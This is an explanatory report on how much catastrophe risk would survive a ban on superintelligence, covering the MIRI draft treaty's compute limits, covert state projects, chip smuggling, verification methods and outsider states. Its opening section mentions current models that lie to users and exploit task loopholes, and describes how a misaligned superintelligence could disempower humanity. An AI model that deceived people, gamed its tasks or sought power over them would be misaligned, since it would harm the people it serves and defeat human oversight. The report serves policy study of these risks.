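# The catastrophe risk that would remain under a ban on superintelligence

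## What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit, and what risk could it leave?

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is artificial intelligence (AI) substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build ASI. Advocates of a ban mainly want to prevent an AI catastrophe, by which they mean human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the world. A ban could make such a catastrophe much less likely, but not impossible. Residual risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe that remains while a ban is in force or after it fails.

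The fear of extinction starts from how developers make modern AI. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, the model's weights, until the system performs well, rather than engineers writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read those weights well enough to tell what the system is aiming at, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a much more capable system with the wrong aims could permanently disempower humanity. It might do so deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a rival AI, or it might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. They doubt that developers will solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI aims that match human interests) before somebody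 builds superintelligence. They cite current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts.

Experts' estimates of the danger vary widely. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They also quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. These are personal judgements, and most of the survey's respondents gave a figure under 10%. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, so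 their case does not depend on the higher estimates.

### Who has called for a ban, and where the calls stand

The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports development. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. According to the institute, the signatories include eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former US National Security Advisor. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would recognise forbidden work.

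Later calls for a ban were more specific. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), written by the head of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments could enforce a treaty because advanced AI depends on a few chip suppliers and on data centres that satellites can see. It also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips might make monitoring impossible within a few years. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, former UK Defence Secretary Des Browne contrasts superintelligence with the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists involved in the test had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne points out that nobody has offered a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

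Two bills followed in September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it and to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want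 a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October another MP, Ben Lake, made the same two demands ahead of a Commons debate (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

As of early December 2026, no country has a ban in force and no treaty contains one. The British government has said that Sobel's bill is not the right approach, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills brought by individual members without government backing very rarely become law. At the United Nations in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, a much weaker commitment than a ban. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

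The United States and China did agree that month to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for artificial intelligence in general (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The dialogue therefore consists of talks about AI, with no prohibition attached. A further understanding in November concerns human control over major military decisions, but Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) observed that neither side had explained how it would work.

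### Three legal definitions of superintelligence

The proposals forbid different things. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a far lower standard than surpassing them at everything, and a court might find that systems already on sale meet it. The test in ControlAI's British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is whether a system could seriously damage national security through its ability to neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, with no comparison to human intelligence.

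Scher and colleagues define ASI, for legal purposes, as an AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors cannot safely test for that, because a system that met the definition would already be what the ban is meant to prevent. No one can confidently predict, before training, what a new system will be able to do either. Their draft agreement therefore sets limits on things that inspectors can count, and presumes that anyone who exceeds those limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI.

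### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft is detailed enough to use as an example. It begins with the United States and China, which lead the world in AI. Neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that sets the detailed limits. Each would also use its own intelligence services to verify the other's compliance, because neither would take the other's word. Other states could join and keep their access to AI chips under supervision, while the parties would refuse to sell chips to states that stayed out.

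The central limits apply to training. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so the total number of FLOP is a rough but usable proxy for danger.

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
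| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling lies below what companies had reached by 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement mentions an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise. Existing models could keep running. In the monitored band, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only approved techniques. The technical body could grant exceptions, even above the ceiling, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

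Counting operations helps only if inspectors know where the computers are. The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), one H100e being the power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that AI data centres use. Any cluster above 16 H100e, roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to stand in a declared facility under monitoring. The figure of 16 fits the training limits. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision. A less precise number format doubles that rate and realistic idle time halves it again, so 16 chips manage about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second:

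- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63.3 million seconds, or 2 years

The owner of a small undeclared cluster could reach the monitored band in about a week, but would need to run it continuously for two years to reach the prohibited one. A lower limit would narrow that gap, but enforcing it would require searching for even smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues already expect small clusters to be hard to find.

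States would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared sites and register them. The technical body would track new chips from the factory through packaging and sale to installation. Any plant that it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The authors think this is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain: Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the lithography machines needed to make them. At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared workloads to tell whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

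Limits on computing power would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it, so the draft restricts research as well. The restrictions cover major improvements in training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, advances in chip manufacture, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Some of this work could continue under monitoring and some would have to stop. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Restrictions on research are harder to verify than limits on chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands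 of people have the relevant skills.

The parties could impose sanctions on anyone whom credible evidence showed to be building ASI and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A party could leave on 12 months' notice, and MIRI explains that the others could use that year to make sure the departing party did not keep the capacity to pursue ASI. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately. They based this judgement partly on the modest abilities of the models then available, and warned that further progress could undermine it.

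### How long the ban would last, and what kind of rule it is

The draft agreement would stay in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. The proposal leaves the exact test open, but suggests that alignment research should first have a years-long record of success, that experts should agree its methods work for ASI, and that there should be strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build it. The 2025 statement also calls for a conditional ban, with fewer conditions. The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and only its pause on advanced AI has an end point. If all goes well, a conditional ban ends with a deliberate decision to build ASI, and the people who make that decision could be wrong about safety. A permanent ban avoids that decision but has to hold for as long as anyone is able to build ASI.

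A ban of this sort, whether conditional or permanent, is a categorical prohibition, which forbids a kind of conduct regardless of how risky each instance is. A regulator could instead set a risk tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept, and allow any project that demonstrably stayed below it. Under the MIRI limits, by contrast, an enforcer needs to establish only that an unauthorised run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, however careful the laboratory was. Under ControlAI's bill, a person who intentionally works towards ASI likewise cannot use good intentions or voluntary safety measures as a defence. But the bill also makes it an offence to recklessly disregard a "substantial risk" of developing ASI, so some cases still depend on a judgement of probability. Whoever sets a computing limit must also decide how much margin to leave, which may amount to choosing a risk tolerance.

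### Four routes by which risk survives

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement might fail. They foresee leaders having to weigh the danger that a secret project succeeds against the danger of scrapping the agreement and building ASI themselves. Catastrophe could still arrive by four routes:

- A state that has joined the ban could run a covert project, a secret effort to build superintelligence out of the inspectors' sight.
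- A non-signatory, meaning a state that has not joined, could build superintelligence itself or shelter a group that does.
- Permitted work could reach dangerous capability, whether through research that the rules allow or through new uses of models that already exist.
- The ban could collapse, because parties withdraw or stop enforcing it, and development could then resume before anyone has learned to make superintelligence safe.

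## Could a country that signed the ban build superintelligence in secret?

A government might sign the ban and still run a secret project, because it suspects the other parties of cheating or wants the advantage for itself. The project's chance of success would depend on how much computing power the government could hide, what its researchers could do with that power, and how long they could work undetected. Several groups have estimated the hidden computing power, but their estimates have wide ranges. Estimates of how long the work would take depend on a disputed assumption about what drives AI research. Estimates of the chance of discovery are no more than informed guesses.

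### How many chips could stay hidden

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would mainly check computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, also treats it as one of the most promising targets for verification.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that the weak point is the search for existing chips that an owner never declared. If the parties cannot monitor a declared facility or a chip factory, they can shut it down, but they cannot shut down a building they don't know about.

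Public data trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Another 1.1 million belong to unidentified Chinese owners, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify most of these owners and leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Researchers using public sources have matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although they looked only for the biggest sites.

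A member of MIRI's own governance team gave a lower guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e for the computing power that would escape the draft agreement's controls, but added that nobody knows. The guess assumes that governments frightened of superintelligence would accept intrusive checks, that they would find the vast majority of existing chips, and that almost no new chips would escape tracking. The remaining computing power would come from chips that owners hid before the agreement began and from non-AI chips, such as gaming processors, that somebody bought up and adapted. It should shrink over the years as hidden chips wear out.

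*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives a larger figure. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before a deal with the United States, could divert about 1.5 million H100e without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That is the median estimate, and the group gives an 80% chance that the true value lies between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that American intelligence finds the chips later. The deal, which the scenario recommends and calls Plan A, differs from a ban, but cheating is a danger under both. Plan A would let declared AI systems keep improving under joint supervision until they matched the best human experts, and would delay superintelligence until about 2040.

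| | MIRI guess | AI Futures Project estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden computing power | 10,000–500,000 H100e | Median about 1.5 million H100e |
| World total for comparison | About 20 million H100e (end of 2025) | About 200 million H100e (start of 2029) |
| Hidden share | About 0.05–2.5% | 0.1–1.4% |
| Who does the hiding | Anyone the controls miss | A Chinese state effort with a year's head start |
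| Basis | One researcher's guess | A model built on expert judgement |

The two ranges overlap almost entirely as shares of the world's chip stock. Most of the difference in absolute numbers comes from timing. MIRI's team proposed an agreement for immediate adoption, while the deal in the AI Futures scenario takes full effect in 2030, after several more years of chip production. A government that delays a ban by a few years should therefore expect a much larger hidden stock, even if its inspectors are equally good.

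The "unambiguous evidence" standard also counts chips that China could take while the United States strongly suspected something but could not prove it. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives a hidden share of 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, at the pessimistic end of the group's range. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, said in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. These figures agree, but they all come from the same team.

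### What chip smuggling shows about leaks

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of how chip controls leak. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's computing power, roughly as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

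Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated the quantity from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and press reports suggest that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch discounted the total because courts have not tested most of these allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% had been detected, with a median of 25%, and reached about 530,000 H100e.

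At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of traders by the number of chips each sold. It assumed between 38 and 150 traders for 2024 and, for most of the period, between 204 and 12,000 chips per trader per year. It also assumed that these traders handled about 82% of smuggled chips and that buyers arranged the rest themselves. This method gave about 700,000 H100e. To get the published figure, Epoch combined this estimate with its export-side estimate, giving more weight to the export side, where prosecutors had supplied specific quantities.

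The two results are reassuringly close, but both have very wide intervals. Much of the export-side estimate depends on an assumed detection rate, which Epoch chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate also resembles earlier ones partly because it shares material with them. Epoch adapted its method for the Chinese market from a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had already used the same study as the starting point for an estimate of 452,000 H100e in total.

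Smuggled chips add substantially to China's own computing power, making up roughly a third of it by Epoch's estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud, and estimates a national total of about 2.8 million H100e. On that broader count, the smuggled share would be closer to a quarter.

A leak of 3% is twice the top of the AI Futures range, but export controls are weaker than the regime a ban would create. Washington has been trying to keep chips out of a country whose government does not forbid their resale. It has no inspectors in Chinese data centres and no register of where each chip ends up, so a chip could go legally to Southeast Asia and then disappear. Under the MIRI draft, China would have to declare its chips, and American inspectors could visit them. Smugglers have also been supplying many separate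 customers, whereas a covert project would need to gather a large stock under one organisation's control without leaving a trail.

In other respects the smuggling record may understate how easily a state could hide chips. Journalists found the traders partly because they advertise to customers, which a state programme would have no reason to do. China also makes some AI chips of its own, which it could divert before they reached a customs post. Chips that have already been smuggled could be among the hardest to register when a ban began, because their makers' sales records may end with a front company. The Epoch estimate is best read as evidence that hundreds of thousands of chips can be smuggled when the receiving state does not cooperate. It is weak evidence of the exact percentage that would escape a treaty with inspections.

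### What a hidden project could build

A hidden project could easily break the ban's numerical limit. At the chip speed underlying MIRI's 16-chip limit, a project with 10,000 H100e would pass the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and one with 500,000 would pass it in 34 minutes. But existing models already exceed that ceiling without being superintelligent, so the project would still have to make the remaining discoveries, and how long that would take is harder to estimate.

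In the branch of AI Futures' scenario where China cheats, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, against some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world total is used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has roughly one two-hundredth of everyone else's research computing power, so its researchers can run fewer experiments and test fewer ideas at scale. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's conclusion that a project with the hidden share of chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion (in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors) and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

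One reader of the scenario was baffled that the covert project would need more than ten years to build superintelligence. In the version where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives about a year after the deal would have taken effect. An author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much rests on that reply. Suppose that the speed of research rises with computing power raised to a power *a*. A task that takes the open effort one year then takes the hidden project

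T = (C_open ÷ C_hidden)^a years,

where C_open is the computing power of the open effort and C_hidden that of the hidden one. If C_open is 100 million H100e, the results are:

| How strongly speed depends on computing power | 500,000 H100e hidden | 1.5 million H100e hidden |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion (*a* = 1) | 200 years | 67 years |
| By its square root (*a* = 1/2) | 14 years | 8 years |
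| By its cube root (*a* = 1/3) | 6 years | 4 years |

This formula is only an illustration, and the AI Futures model has many more parts. In the formula, an answer of a little over a decade corresponds to roughly a square-root dependence. A modestly weaker dependence, or a larger hidden stock, would bring the answer well below ten years.

The comparison with the whole world's research may also overstate how much the ban would slow a secret project. Competing companies duplicate much of one another's work, so the pace of progress may depend more on what the leading company has than on the total. If the leader had a fifth of the total, the ratio would fall from 200 to 40, and the square-root answer from 14 years to about 6.

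*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how much computing power limits frontier research, and that studies of automated research disagree about it. Small experiments have produced useful results. One review of the innovations behind two leading models found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100e for about half of them. But people in the industry report that many ideas work in small tests and fail at scale, and some of the most important improvements bring much larger gains in large training runs. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a hidden project would struggle to find the improvements that matter most, or to confirm that it had found them.

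Another objection is that the hidden project may already have all the hardware it needs. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, about the same as some estimates of the human brain's computing power. If those estimates are right, 1.5 million H100e could run more than a million human-scale minds. The estimates are very uncertain, and nobody knows how to write the software. But a conceptual breakthrough, whether made by the project's own researchers or picked up from research elsewhere, could suddenly shorten the decade.

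A member of the AI Futures team considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal begins when AI systems are already automating AI research. A cheating state would then start with copies of AI systems that can do research well, and would need less further progress to reach superintelligence. Replacing human researchers with software would also make the project easier to hide, because human researchers are scarce and can talk to inspectors.

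#### Why a long halt changes the comparison

Kokotajlo argued in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. He was talking about Plan A, under which the declared projects continue. Under a ban they would stop, so even a slow covert project could reach superintelligence first if it kept going.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one author considered a long halt in which governments also dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. The author wrote that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give it a larger one under the halt. By 2040 the project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from completely automating AI research, while everyone else had stopped. The author did not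 think it obvious whether Plan A or the halt was safer.

Plan A's corresponding weakness is that it requires developers to publish their research, which a covert project could read. A ban that restricted research would give the project less to copy.

A critic in the same exchange thought the halt would be safer than Plan A, because under Plan A a state that secretly built a smarter AI could connect it to huge data centres, factories full of robots and fleets of drones. In a world without those, the AI would first have to get them built, and satellites would probably see the construction. This argument holds if the AI would need ordinary industry to gain power, and the critic conceded that it would fail against an AI able to build decisive weapons in a basement.

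Chip failures would also make a secret project harder. The critic believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, although MIRI's team knows of no good estimate. If the figure is roughly right, a project that needs more than a decade would have to replace its whole stock at least once, while inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. A project that needs four or six years might not have to replace many.

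### How inspectors would look for it

Several reports in mid-2025 worked out how states could check compliance with an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) catalogued the options, from spies to analysis of the power grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) described six layers of checks, including security features in the chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) was also broadly optimistic, but warned that technical and political barriers would limit agreements on some uses of AI, such as its use on small devices in weapons.

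Much of this work concerns facilities that a state has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these reports, and found less attention to locating hidden capacity. Inspectors searching for it would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

**Supply-chain records.** Sales records, customs data and company accounts can show that chips are missing, even when they do not show where the chips went. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could also expose an undeclared site. Supply-chain records should be most useful for tracking chips sold by foreign companies and least useful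 for chips that a state made at home.

A data centre with about 10,000 H100e draws roughly 10 megawatts, and the equipment that removes its heat usually looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, data centres increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their detection threshold of 10,000 H100e rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

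Electricity use is another clue. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 would need about 650 megawatts, the output of a sizeable power station. But computing power per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After four years at that rate, the same computing power would need only about 100 megawatts. Many factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so a steady load alone is weak evidence of a secret data center. A state can also generate power away from the public grid.

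These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a country were deliberately hiding facilities, the parties could not fully rule out ones of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. The AI Futures project of 500,000 H100e would therefore need either one exceptionally well-hidden complex or several sites, each of which inspectors might find.

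A state could also spread its training over many clusters, each too small to require registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the original draft agreement did not adequately address this. MIRI has since changed the definition of a registrable cluster to count memory as well as processing speed. In its simulations, this change nearly doubled the cost of such an operation and forced the evader to use five times as many sites. A frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret, which is plausible given how many people it would involve. However, the result comes from extrapolating published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, and better methods of distributed training would weaken it.

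**Inspections.** A suspicious building is little use as evidence until someone can go inside. Scher proposes international search warrants and short-notice inspections that the host state could not refuse. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives states the right to demand short-notice inspections, but none has yet used it. Inspections can settle questions about a known site but are much less help in finding one, and Baker and colleagues expect them to struggle against well-hidden data centres with strong operational security.

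**Whistleblowers and intelligence.** Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research. Eight of them are aimed at covert projects, and whistleblowing is the top priority. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add anonymous channels and asylum for a whistleblower's family. Interviews with the few researchers who have the relevant skills could also expose a project. If several dozen well-known researchers disappeared from public life, that would be a clue too.

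Intelligence agencies would look for the same people through intercepted communications, financial records and informants. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few chips. Copies of an AI system are also harder to track than human researchers. They have no families to move, and no conscience of the kind that has led people to become informants.

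Many of these tools also have not been built yet. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their cooperation, and that the government work with industry to prototype verification technology. If a ban were signed soon, governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and customs records at first, and add the more specialised methods later.

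### The odds of staying hidden

A covert project has to avoid discovery every year, so small differences in the annual hazard (the chance of discovery in a given year, if it has not happened already) compound. If the annual hazard *h* is constant, the project's chance of staying secret for *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. Its chance of staying secret for ten years is about 11% (0.8^10) if the hazard is 20%, and about 60% (0.95^10) if the hazard is 5%.

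| Chance of discovery each year | Survives 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 4% |

The length of a secret project matters about as much as the quality of the search for it. If the search has a 20% chance of detecting the project each year, a state that needs five years has about a one in three chance of finishing undetected, and a state that needs fourteen years has about a 4% chance.

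Several weak ways of detecting a secret project can be much stronger in combination. If four independent kinds of evidence each had a 5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the combined annual chance would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Real methods are unlikely to be so independent, which would lower the combined chance. A government that is good at keeping its employees quiet is probably also good at disguising purchases, and whatever hides a project from one agency may also hide it from another.

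Uncertainty about a secret project's yearly chance of being caught also helps the cheat. Suppose the parties think that chance is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The project's chance of lasting ten years is then the average of the two survival rates, 60% and 11%, which is about 35%. Using the average yearly chance of 12.5% would give only 26%. A project that lasted ten years would also probably be one of the well-hidden ones, so the chance of catching it in the eleventh year would be lower than in the first. AI Futures expects the opposite trend. In its scenario, better lie detectors and verification technology leave the parties very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

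The 25% detection rate in the smuggling study is no guide to a realistic annual hazard of detection, because it is Epoch's assumption about the share of past smuggling that eventually came to light, with no time limit. The critic in the AI 2040 discussion thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would expose a covert project. If that meant within ten years, it would imply an annual hazard of at least 11%. The critic also argued that neither the United States nor China would try, because both would know the odds, expect an attack on any discovered site, and fear superintelligence themselves. Another participant replied that fear alone does not remove the temptation, because each state could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little beyond whatever limit the two had agreed.

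The other parties also have to discover a covert project early enough to act. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but not the response to it. The first evidence might be a discrepancy in shipping records or a single informant whose story nobody can confirm. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council needs the consensus of two states. If one of them were the accused, its rival might have to decide alone whether the evidence justified sanctions or an attack, and the project could continue in the meantime.

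## Could a country or group outside the ban build it?

A state that never joined the ban would not be subject to its inspections, so it could openly announce its plans, recruit researchers and build data centres visible to other countries' satellites. The ban's members would put less effort into finding the project and more into denying it the chips, equipment, experts and software it needs.

The outsiders' chances depend heavily on which countries stay out of the ban. The MIRI draft assumes that the United States and China both join. eva b and co-authors instead recommend that middle powers form a binding agreement without waiting for the superpowers, although they believe that middle powers lack the means to compete seriously in the race. The outsiders could then include the two countries closest to superintelligence. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI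 computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold new lithography machines, processors and memory from both, but it could not take back the chips they already have. Export controls look much more promising if both superpowers are inside the ban, as the MIRI draft assumes.

### How outsiders could weaken the ban

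In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a single reckless project outside the ban could cancel out every member's restraint. An outside state might run that project itself. A member could also move forbidden research to laboratories there that inspectors can't visit, or secretly collaborate with that state's government. Even the possibility of such arrangements could damage the ban by making members trust one another less.

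Companies outside the ban would avoid the costs of compliance and could undercut companies inside it. They would have a strong reason to lobby their governments against joining, and to work ever closer to superintelligence for the profits. Development outside the ban seems more likely to begin with this kind of drift than with an openly declared race to superintelligence, because drift requires no government decision. Members would have to pay to monitor even a harmless outsider, and MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over their share of the cost.

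Emigration would make all of this worse. In a companion post on covert projects, the MIRI Technical Governance Team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and repeats a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier progress. Its author's gut estimate is that if the top 500 stopped frontier research, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps 33% of its current rate. If that is anywhere near right, a state that recruited a few dozen of these people would gain a great deal.

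Under MIRI's proposal, members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it could still face arrest. Members would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, and would pay for jobs in safer fields, which would force an outside project to offer higher salaries. These measures should work fairly well on someone with a family and a house in a member state, but much less well on a citizen of the outside state who goes home.

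### How soon others could catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that China would need about six months to catch up if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are estimates of the time needed to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

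More recent measurements of the Chinese lag are slightly longer than six months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, and listed export controls among the causes.

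Some of the spread comes from the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. An analyst has to compare it with the next model above or below, which biases the answer, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results.

Other reports describe near parity. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. These are gaps in score, not time, so they do not contradict the estimates in months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models did better. In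 March 2026 Anthropic was rated 1,503 and Alibaba, the highest-placed Chinese company, was rated 1,449. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 54-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 58% of the time. A developer could need months of work to close even that small gap.

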